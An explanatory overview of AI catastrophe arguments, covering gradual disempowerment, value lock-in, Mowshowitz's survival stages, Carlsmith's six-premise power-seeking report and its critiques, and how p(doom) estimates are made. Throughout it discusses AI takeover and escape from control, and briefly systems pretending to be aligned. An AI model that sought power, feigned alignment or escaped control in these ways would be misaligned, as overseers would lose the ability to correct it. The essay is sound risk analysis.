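Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions over to AI systems. If a company keeps managers who make slower and worse decisions than an AI system would, it loses business to a rival that has replaced its managers, so it replaces them too. A government or an army under pressure from its rivals faces the same choice. Each handover is sensible for the organisation that makes it, and every system does what its owner asks. But as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the argument, once enough organisations have done this, society's main systems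 no longer respond to human feedback or control. Preventing this requires many competitors to hold back together, since any one that holds back alone falls behind.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part of the process, in which widely used, capable AI pushes people out of all paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy would have to come after the technology exists, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A developer could not fix the problem by changing its model.

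*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a related account that ends in collapse. It contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment, wear down institutions and public trust over the years. No single harm threatens civilisation, but eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, the economy might keep growing even as it no longer depended on people.

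Windows on Theory argues that a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy, because voters in economic pain would force the government to help them. Fear of AI already unites American voters of both parties. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would ignore mass poverty in its early stages. The argument is weaker for later stages because it assumes that elections still determine what governments do, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is partly about how that could stop being true.

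Another possible weakness is that these scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. A long interruption would give people time to notice what they were losing. However, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require any single great advance, so AI would have to stop improving quite early to rule it out.

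### Poor values made permanent

Bad governments and bad moral ideas have usually ended because rulers die, subjects rebel and later generations disagree with their parents. Obedient AI systems could weaken all three causes of change. They do not age, they need not sympathise with rebels, and they could keep enforcing rulers' wishes long after the rulers have died.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned if its goals match those of the people it serves at one moment, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match as theirs change. A powerful system that was only statically aligned would go on pursuing whatever people wanted when they built it. Dynamic alignment avoids this, but makes the system more useful to someone carrying out a long and complicated plan to take power.

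Even a well-meaning generation that made its values permanent would probably preserve some error it could not see. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures*, that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong.

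Moorhouse and MacAskill also think lasting mistakes may become possible soon after advanced AI arrives. If AI sets off very rapid industrial growth, people could begin settling other star systems within years or decades. Whoever gets there first might keep nearly all the resources that humanity can ever reach. Avoiding permanent decisions would not remove the risk, since values could also drift into something worthless if nobody protected them. The condition is therefore hard to define and harder to meet, because people must keep what is good in their values while remaining able to correct what is bad.

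### Which arrangements could last?

Lasting stability requires more than getting through these dangers once. In *Stages of Survival* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines what it would take by sorting possible worlds according to who controls AGIs and how many groups have them. He calls this a "fake framework", meaning a simplification he finds useful. The earliest stages come before anyone has built an AGI. The table shows the main later stages and what he thinks each would need to last without catastrophe.

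| | One AGI, or one group in charge | A few groups | Many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control every AGI | Nobody else must be able to build one | The groups must coordinate | Nobody must be able to release one |
| People control some AGIs but not others | Does not arise | The groups must contain the stray systems | Governments must enforce strict limits worldwide |
| AGIs control the future | Its concern for people must last | Their concern must survive some competition | Their concern must survive constant competition |

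Mowshowitz expects the world to drift by default towards the bottom right of this table, as more groups learn to build AGIs and more AGIs escape control. Moving back is possible but usually much harder.

He thinks that if many people each have an AGI, the AGIs are unlikely to all stay under control for long, because some owners would release theirs on purpose. People have already campaigned to "free" Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and he doubts that any ordinary punishment would deter such people. It would have to be technically impossible for anyone to release their own AGI, which he considers extremely difficult to achieve.

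Once some AGIs are outside human control, people could use the AGIs they still control to recapture them or keep them poor. Heavy taxes and restrictions might leave the uncontrolled AGIs competing with one another for a fixed pool of resources, with nothing left over for expansion. But an AGI could pay people to act for it, and investigators might not be able to tell who was working for whom. Countries would also have to cooperate on intrusive enforcement, even though any of them could gain by relaxing it.

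If AGIs run the world, people survive only if the AGIs keep choosing to keep them alive. Looking after people uses resources, so AGIs that do it are at a disadvantage when competing with those that don't. Their concern for people would have to survive this pressure through many rapid generations of change. Mowshowitz considers other hopes, such as that AGIs would respect human property rights or find people interesting, but thinks history gives little reason to rely on them. He also finds it implausible, if not contradictory, that people would still decide the future in a world where most AGIs are beyond human control.

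That leaves few candidates. One group could control all AGIs, or a few groups could cooperate, provided that they had solved alignment and could keep everyone else out. A pivotal act might keep others out, or building an AGI might remain too expensive for them. Humanity could also decide never to build AGI. Mowshowitz concludes that building AGIs may or may not kill people even if alignment is solved.

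A reader objected that all this assumes AGI would be close to godlike. If running one mind of Einstein's ability took half a data centre, and self-improvement could only double its performance, a stray AGI would be a nuisance and the world might look much like today's. This is a serious objection to the claim that any arrangement with many AGIs is unstable, since much of Mowshowitz's argument for that claim depends on AGIs being able to outcompete people. It does not answer concerns about misuse or tyranny, which require only that AI make its owners much stronger than their opponents.

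Mowshowitz excludes from his discussion catastrophes that people cause while in control of their AGIs. This omission matters because putting a single group in charge of every AGI looks like the easiest arrangement to keep stable, but it is also the one in which that group could most easily become a tyranny.

### Where the conditions conflict

Anyone trying to satisfy the whole list therefore faces trade-offs, starting with alignment itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques, because of how they work, plausibly raise the risk of misuse.

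The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. The second model's scores then guide further training of the first. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but the procedure works with any preferences, so someone who wanted a ruthless assistant could reward ruthlessness. Constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI model gives the feedback, has the same drawback, and its developers warned in 2022 that it made harmful systems easier to train. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs, can make a model either more or less honest.

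Corrigibility, a common goal in safety research, creates a similar difficulty. A corrigible system lets people correct its goals, which protects them if they made a mistake in training it. But it may also let a thief or a dictator change those goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", and they examine only a few techniques. Their argument is strongest for people who can retrain a model, since nobody disputes that the methods are general. It is weaker for ordinary users, because developers also train their systems to refuse harmful requests. The conflict also does not extend to every safety measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect slower races between developers, outside assessments before release and clear legal liability to reduce both misalignment and misuse, or at least not to reduce one while increasing the other.

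Publishing a model's weights is a harder case because it lets independent researchers study the model and keeps a few companies from monopolising it, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Windows on Theory treats this as part of a wider choice between control and distribution. Tighter control makes misuse harder but concentrates power. Distributing AI more widely helps citizens and watchdogs keep up with the powerful, but it also equips terrorists.

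The author prefers to restrict only specific, measurable dangers and otherwise keep powerful models open to the public. He thinks AI monitors can ease the conflict. A North Korean officer who risks only a refusal may as well try to use an American model for an attack, but he will hesitate if a monitor might expose the plan. The monitors could also protect privacy, because operators could limit what the monitors report and erase the data they review.

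Mowshowitz's *Stages of Survival* finds lasting safety mostly where very few groups control AGI, while Windows on Theory says a future under a small unelected group would be bad even if everyone were well off. Lasting safety and broad control are incompatible if a single misused or stray AGI could overpower everyone else. Wide distribution becomes much safer if good actors with more computing power can reliably defeat bad ones, a hope expressed in Windows on Theory. Until someone knows which is true, effort spent on one condition may lower the odds of another, which complicates multiplying those odds.

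### The highest bar

People could avoid every one of these catastrophes and still fall far short of the best feasible future. *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, models a future's value as the product of separate factors, so a single mistake could be enough to lose most of that value. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of a possible 1. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, so the future loses about 98% of its possible value, mainly because of the third factor. If that factor had scored 0.9, the product would have been about 0.64, high enough to count as "mostly great".

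The factors represent questions such as how many people should exist, what makes a life go well, and how much suffering is acceptable for the sake of freedom. These questions often have no cautious answer. Giving digital minds full rights, including the vote, would stop them from being treated as property, but they could soon outnumber humans and take over government, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks that human values in particular matter. A world full of blissful minds with no friendships or knowledge might be nearly ideal or nearly worthless, depending on which theory of wellbeing is correct.

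The main objection is that morality may be less demanding than this. Many people would say that a world of free, rich and happy people has achieved most of what matters, whatever they choose to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing". On these views, falling short on one factor takes away less of the future's value, and nearly any peaceful and prosperous future is good enough.

They reply that an easygoing view is surprisingly difficult to spell out. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that stayed in our galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. If there is instead a ceiling on how much good humanity can add, a smaller society could get close to it. But if the view adds up good and bad things separately and limits how much the good can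 count, even a tiny proportion of bad things can spoil the result. In their model, one part in 10²² of all resources is enough. An easygoing view therefore has to let the good offset the bad before it applies the ceiling, and they think such views have serious problems of their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show that easygoing views have theoretical drawbacks, but many people may be willing to accept them. Their argument also considers only moral views that can compare any two futures and put a number on each, which they admit is a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks that some good futures can't be ranked against each other has no single "best" to fall short of. A reader of their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, raised the more practical difficulty that people disagree about what is best, and that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could call anything they liked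 ideal.

Even on their own scale, a future that falls far short need not be bleak. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value as barren or hollow, since it might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

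## Can the six-premise case for AI catastrophe be turned into a list of required successes?

Unlike Soares and Yudkowsky, who list what must go right with AI, Carlsmith listed what must go wrong in a 2021 report. He argued that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 if six premises were all true, and he put the chance of that at only about 5%. On this breakdown, humanity escapes catastrophe if any one premise is false. Several readers, including Soares, replied that this makes survival look easier than it is, and they tried to recast the argument as a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive.

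### The six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some kinds of work that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that such a system would seek power if it had the wrong objectives. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up, because a power-seeking system would also try to stop the people dealing with it.

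He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
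5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The six figures multiply to 5.1%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the report's six figures unchanged. He doesn't put much trust in any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

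Carlsmith's reasons for doubting each premise also describe ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. Premise 2 could be false because collections of specialised programs, none of which makes its own plans, do most jobs well enough. Premise 3 could be false because training strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe does much to prevent it. A system might pretend to be aligned, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour that only some systems would have a reason for and that developers will probably be looking for.

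Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before premise 4 comes true, meaning AI failures serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that they cannot respond. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Premise 5 requires the loss of all human power, and a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from that. People might respond to damage on that scale with recalls, new laws or international bans. Carlsmith says little about premise 6, but he mentions that AI systems that took over might create a good future by themselves.

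### Why survival looks easy

Carlsmith's figures imply a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, a 13% chance that people can build them but have no strong incentive to, and a 31% chance that the incentive exists but alignment is not much harder than misalignment. The argument therefore has about a 79% chance of failing at one of its first three premises. In those cases, a misaligned system need never do serious damage, and nobody has to bring one back under control.

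However, avoiding this catastrophe is not enough for a good outcome. Suppose a driver will die in a particular collision only if another car crosses the line, she fails to see it and her airbag doesn't work. Preventing any one of these would keep her from dying in that collision, but to get home safely she must also avoid other accidents.

The 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070 is mostly a chance of delay, since someone might build them in 2075. If they do become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's figures give a risk of about 8% instead of 5%, and he agrees that a later deadline would also raise the estimate. In the 13% of cases without strong incentives to build them, there might still be many very capable AI programs that terrorists could use. In the 31% where alignment is manageable, a dictator could have an army of perfectly obedient systems.

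Carlsmith deliberately leaves out such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power or misaligned systems do harm without seeking power. He also calls it a lower bound for the cases he does mean to cover, because someone might deploy a power-seeking system by accident even though it looked unattractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these exceptions. His 95% is therefore the chance of avoiding one kind of catastrophe before one date, and he doesn't present it as the chance that things go well.

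### Soares's review

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares praised the report's reasoning but thought 5% was much too low. He started with a shorter, three-premise version from the report's appendix: APS systems become feasible by 2070, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still deploy, and misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith's probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares's are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that humanity has more time than he expects.

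So anyone who thinks each of Carlsmith's premises is nearly certain will get a high probability of catastrophe from his structure. But Soares suspected that the structure had influenced the numbers through what he and his colleagues call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split an event into many stages and give each one too moderate a probability. He thought he had made the same mistake. When he quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69%, which was lower than his figure for the shorter argument, even though both reach the same conclusion. He took this as a sign that his figures for the later premises were too low.

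Carlsmith had tried to guard against the effects of wording by restating the argument in positive terms. The short version gives a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, it gives a 65% chance that alignment is not much harder than misalignment. If alignment is much harder, it gives an 80% chance that misaligned systems don't disempower people on a catastrophic scale. These three ways of avoiding catastrophe contribute 35, 42 and 18 percentage points respectively, for a total of about 95%.

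Soares objected that this only repeats the original calculation. The positive version is disjunctive, since each line is another way for humanity to escape catastrophe. It therefore has to give 95% if the negative version gives 5%. If every line gets 50%, the chance of safety is seven in eight with three lines and 63 in 64 with six. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version for a different problem. Some people feel that doubting a claim is more virtuous than accepting it, so they give low probabilities to whatever claim they are given. Asking them to doubt that humanity will be fine is a reasonable way to test for that habit, but it can't show whether survival needs several things to go right.

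To show what a conjunctive argument for survival would look like, Soares made one up. Suppose that humanity will still be alive in 2070 only if all three of these hold:

- it has at least 20 years to prepare;
- alignment turns out to be fairly easy;
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it.

A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. None of the figures sounds especially gloomy, but multiplied together they give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says they are not his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful, though he doubted that humanity needs all three.

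The example is useful mainly because it exposes a contradiction. Someone who accepted both calculations would believe that power-seeking AI has about a 5% chance of causing catastrophe by 2070, and also that humanity has a 77.5% chance of not surviving until then. Some other disaster would have to account for more than 70 percentage points of risk, and neither man suggests one. So either Carlsmith's premises leave out many of the ways misaligned AI could win, or some of the three conditions aren't necessary, or some of the probabilities are badly wrong. Rewording one of the arguments doesn't address what Soares sees as the real difficulty, which is reconciling a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival.

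Carlsmith defended his premises in replies that appear alongside the review. He thought practically any scenario in which AI destroys humanity's prospects involves more than a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power, and that the main scenarios also involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He could think of exceptions, mostly cases where the incentives are weaker than he assumed or alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway. He did not think these made up anything near half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

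Soares also denied that one can freely choose which outcome to describe as requiring several things to happen together. A prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you really does require several unlikely events, and treating them as one would be a mistake. A good breakdown has a separate premise for each thing that reasonable people can be separately unsure about. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive by nature, needing every premise to hold, and others disjunctive, needing only one. He thought the case for survival was conjunctive.

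### Lifland's win conditions

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, explained the same complaint with an idea from strategy board games. Good players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they feel confident of winning even though the game isn't over. He argued that people thinking about AI should likewise ask how likely humanity is to reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and not only how likely humanity is to avoid catastrophe.

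In the final position he has in mind, aligned APS systems use the universe well and leave almost no chance that anyone will ever build a misaligned one. In one possible intermediate position, the leading developers might agree to slow down while AI systems too limited to count as APS monitor for dangerous projects. Researchers could meanwhile work on alignment, perhaps with help from software copies of human brains. This is close to what a stable aftermath requires, though Lifland also wants the future to be good.

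Lifland accepts that either way of asking the question should give the right answer in principle, but he expects people's answers to differ in practice for two reasons. First, Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one or a few particular AI systems and ask whether they would disempower humanity, but safety depends on whether any of the many groups able to build such a system will ever deploy one that does. Second, if there are many groups and nothing stops new ones from joining them, very high probabilities for the later premises may be correct, but people hesitate to give them because they sound overconfident.

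| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder than misalignment | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 30% | 69% |

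Lifland put the chance of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35–40% and the chance of one that fits the six premises at 30%, so he added only 5 to 10 percentage points for everything Carlsmith's argument leaves out. He differs from Carlsmith mainly in giving premises 3, 4 and 5 higher probabilities, although thinking about win conditions may have led him to some of those figures. He said he might later make forecasts in terms of win conditions, but he didn't estimate the probability of reaching one in his review.

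Carlsmith answered that the question of an almost ideal outcome is too broad for a report about power-seeking AI. He would have to estimate the chances that people misuse aligned systems and that the future turns out mediocre without any obvious disaster, as well as the risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody will deploy an APS system that disempowers humanity, and that the report could have emphasized this more.

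Lifland conceded that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's subject, but replied that one can ask which states of the world are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking which are ideal. This seems right, because the question arises even for someone who cares only about misaligned AI. Suppose that in 2069 governments are struggling to contain one dangerous system after another. Under Carlsmith's argument, that world would count as a success if they held out for another year, even though it would not be safe.

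### Larsen's premise-by-premise rewriting

The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen considered what the world would be like if each premise were false. He repeatedly argued that a good outcome also requires many things to go right, so the failure of a single premise isn't enough to produce one. He did not object to premise 1, since everything else depends on when APS systems arrive.

Premise 2 puzzled him because he could not picture a world in which nobody had a strong incentive to build APS systems. People already want to build them for money, power, status and scientific discovery. Even if those incentives disappeared, which is unlikely, someone might still deploy an APS system because they personally wanted to.

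He also thought catastrophe could happen even if alignment is not very hard. For example, an alignment method might work well but need slightly more computing power, so that companies that used it gradually lost business to companies that didn't. He added that aligned AI could still lead to dictatorship or the permanent adoption of bad values.

A reader replied that dictatorship and bad values should not count as alignment failures, because both can happen even after developers solve alignment. The reader added that values can only be bad relative to somebody's values. The first point is correct and shows how much Larsen had widened the subject. Carlsmith could accept both examples without changing any of his numbers. The examples count against premise 3 only if one takes "alignment is not much harder than misalignment" to mean that things will go well.

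Larsen thought premise 4 contained much of the real problem. Something has to change the world's default course to avoid damaging failures, and he described two ways this might happen. Laboratories and governments might make a reliable agreement not to deploy APS systems until they have solved alignment. Alternatively, developers might solve alignment and then make the world harder to attack by restricting access to computing power, greatly improving cybersecurity, and finding and shutting down dangerous training runs. Neither follows simply from premise 4 being false, and each could fail at several points.

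He considered premise 5 extremely hard to avoid, and closely tied to how quickly AI improves. Premise 6 could be false if a warning shot led people to cooperate and they then handed power to a benevolent AI system for good reasons. But the important successes in that story all come earlier, and they are why losing power does no harm. Carlsmith would not count this handover, since his premises concern unintended losses of power.

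Larsen still liked the general method and did not propose replacing it with a simple list of successes. He wanted a branching tree with more steps toward both a good outcome and disaster. That seems better than a single chain in either direction because it can include worlds where people fail at one step and recover later.

### From gaps in the argument to obstacles

Someone made the same move against another sceptical argument, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. In it, the researcher Katja Grace lists gaps in the usual reasoning that superhuman AI would come to control the future, and describes how things might look if each gap matters. She did not claim that nobody could fill the gaps. She thought AI was a reasonable thing to worry about but couldn't see how anyone would come to consider catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

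A commenter suggested an exercise that might show her how. The exercise is to ask, for each of her scenarios, whether the world has reached existential security, which is much the same as a stable aftermath, and if it hasn't, to list the main obstacles that remain. The commenter expected a long list and put the risk at about 80%. Lifland said he agreed with the direction of the argument.

One of the gaps Grace identifies concerns human values. People used to worry that an AI system might learn nearly everything about what we value but leave out something vital. Grace points out that programs that learn to generate human faces don't leave out the nose. If AI systems learned our values equally well, that might remove one cause of misalignment, but the commenter's exercise would continue. As other readers pointed out, the systems might understand our values without acting on them. Even if they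 did act on them, somebody could still build a different system that didn't.

The exercise is a good test of whether a hopeful scenario is as safe as it sounds, but a much weaker way to estimate risk. Grace's scenarios are alternatives, so requiring humanity to overcome the obstacles from all of them would make survival look harder than it is. If AI systems reliably care about what people want, for example, humanity doesn't also have to defeat systems that don't care. Existential security is also a very high standard. A world can survive without it for decades and still reach it later, just as the world has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without becoming safe from them.

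Another reader doubted that people should estimate risk from a long list of obstacles, because the obstacles are correlated. This reader also disliked making security the goal, since that seems to put reducing risk ahead of making the future as good as possible.

### A chain of required successes

Reversing any one of Carlsmith's premises is enough to avoid his catastrophe, and the later reversals matter only if the earlier ones have failed. Requiring all six would make no sense, because people would have to be unable to build APS systems and also succeed in controlling them. To get a list of requirements, one has to ask what must go right in the area each premise covers for a good outcome to last.

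1. **Enough time.** The reverse of premise 1 is that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Humanity doesn't need that, but it does need to be ready when they arrive. The translation works only if one adds a claim about how much preparation is enough, such as the 20 years in Soares's example.
2. **Restraint by everyone.** Weak incentives would not stop a curious or careless developer. The matching requirement is that nobody deploys a dangerous APS system for any reason. This is a new and much stronger claim, because Carlsmith's premise is about the incentives that developers face in general, while the requirement covers every group able to build one.
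3. **Workable alignment.** Here the translation is nearly exact. Developers must be able to build APS systems that don't seek power in the situations they actually meet, at a cost that developers will accept. Alignment doesn't have to be easy, since the premise only compares it with misalignment. The one addition is that the methods must keep working as systems become more capable.
4. **No trillion-dollar failure.** This would be welcome, but it isn't a requirement. Even after such a failure, Carlsmith gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Soares thinks that few systems could do so much damage without also being able to kill everyone. If he is right, failing here nearly always means failing at the next step too, and a list that counted both would count one danger twice.
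5. **Lasting control.** People must stop any AI system from permanently taking power against their will. This translates directly if a good outcome includes human control, but a good outcome also needs it to last. Carlsmith's argument ends in 2070, and the requirement doesn't.
6. **Good use of power.** The reverse of premise 6 is that humanity's loss of power turns out not to be a catastrophe. If people keep control, nobody needs that to be true. The requirement becomes that whoever holds power, whether people or AI systems, uses it well. This adds the most, because it brings in tyranny, catastrophic misuse and the permanent adoption of bad values, all of which Carlsmith set aside.

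Most of Carlsmith's probabilities do not carry over to this chain. His 60% chance that people avoid disempowerment applies to a world where alignment has proved very hard and AI has already done enormous damage, so it can't serve as the chance of keeping control in general. He gives no figure for whether humanity will have enough time, whether every developer will hold back, or whether those in power will use it well. Only the third item has a nearly usable figure. He gives a 60% chance that aligned APS systems will not be much harder to build than misaligned ones, given that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. Anyone multiplying along the chain has to estimate the other probabilities themselves.

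## What are the estimates for each condition based on?

Estimates for a single condition, such as developers solving alignment in time, come from personal judgement, surveys, panels of forecasters, or tests of existing AI systems. There are no past cases to count, as an insurer counts house fires, because nobody has yet tried to align a system far cleverer than people, or to keep a world that contains such systems stable. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity. People in the industry instead quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

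### Personal judgement

Most published figures are one person's opinion. SSC Podcast (2023), an audio version of the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed several. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the risk at 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, Lifland at 35% and Yudkowsky at more than 90%. If they were all answering the same question, some must have been far off, and the figures don't show who was closest.

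They may not have been answering the same question. The list gave Paul Christiano 10–20%, but a month later he told a podcast that there was perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, as Fortune (2023) reported. He may not have changed his mind, because the two figures match different estimates in *My views on "doom"*, published around the same time. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits his 22% for takeover into a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems build even smarter ones, which later do. His 46% for an irreversibly ruined future adds 9% for mass death without a takeover and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The 10–20% is close to his 15% for takeover by human-built systems, and the "50-50" is close to the 46%.

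A breakdown like this is more useful than a single overall figure because it shows how much risk would remain if one condition held. On Christiano's numbers, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 78%, but that includes a 24% chance that things still end badly. So even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system, humanity would have nearly a one in three chance (24/78) of ruining its future.

Christiano gave less thought to that second figure than to the first. He said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his work, and that he had considered the other questions only in passing. He also said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new. He offered the numbers to tell people what he believed, and did not derive them from a model.

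Judgement is the only method that can take account of everything a person knows, including untestable arguments, but nobody can check the result. Staff at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, guessed at the chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI systems themselves don't take over. Their answers ranged from 2% to 20%, even though they work on the same scenarios.

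### Surveys and panels of forecasters

Some estimates come from surveys, which draw on the judgement of many people in a field. SSC Podcast's list includes a median of 5–10% for the chance of disaster, from Katja Grace's survey of machine learning researchers, and an average of about 30% among people who work on alignment. The alignment group's average may be higher because people who already expect disaster are more likely to join the field, which would make the estimate too gloomy, or because they have spent more time on the question. A survey can't show which explanation is right. Neither figure gives estimates for separate conditions.

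The most detailed estimates by a group come from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a panel of them to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) describes the results. The forecasters first reviewed his report and gave their estimates individually. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and in May 2023 it asked for final answers and took the median. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, paid for the work.

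| Premise | Panel's median, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder than misalignment | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, since he gave only 40% for the third premise, but much more optimistic about what would happen after alignment failed. If misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith thought they would have a 40% chance of going on to disempower humanity, and the panel thought 5%. So the panel's low estimate of the overall risk came mainly from confidence that people would contain AI failures, and hardly at all from confidence that developers would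 prevent them.

The panel's overall estimate for all six premises was 1%, about five times the product of its median estimates for each premise. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 80% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 80%, and a third gives both 10%. Their overall estimates are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. Multiplying a panel's published medians may therefore give an estimate that hardly any of its members would accept.

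The answers also depended heavily on definitions. The panel gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by the same year. Carlsmith notes that the two terms mean different things, but he isn't sure the difference justifies such a large gap. One forecaster gave separate answers for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. On a separate question, the panel gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

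Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards the panel's. The written reviews had not persuaded him, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. He was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He also considered the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics, which a good forecasting record does not qualify someone to judge. Yet he admitted that forecasting skill may consist mostly of weighing considerations correctly, which a written review does not easily show. If so, finding the reviews unconvincing is a weak reason to ignore the panel's numbers.

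Panels can make people defend their views to each other, but they don't always. Carlsmith cited a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as evidence that superforecasters give lower numbers even after engaging with the arguments. A participant replied that their group had hardly argued at all, and that the estimates had taken much less effort than outsiders supposed.

More discussion might not produce agreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to pick out the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then looked for points where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman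 Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues analysed only what guests said on one podcast, so they can't show how experts in general reason. But they cite an earlier project in which experts on both sides spent months in structured discussion and barely converged. If the disagreement is about the future, tests of current AI systems will narrow it only as far as the two sides agree on what those tests imply about later systems.

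### Estimates that depend on political will

All these methods work less well when the odds of one condition depend on another. For example, whether developers solve alignment in time depends partly on how much time they have, which depends on governments and competitors.

Christiano put the chance that human-built systems take over at 15%, taking into account the efforts people will probably make to prevent it. Without such efforts, he thought it would be more like 50%. He added that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies want products that work and would do some of the same things anyway. A reader who put the chance of takeover at 95% or more turned out to mean the chance if whatever measures people try prove inadequate. That figure is bound to be high, because inadequate measures are by definition ones that don't solve the problem.

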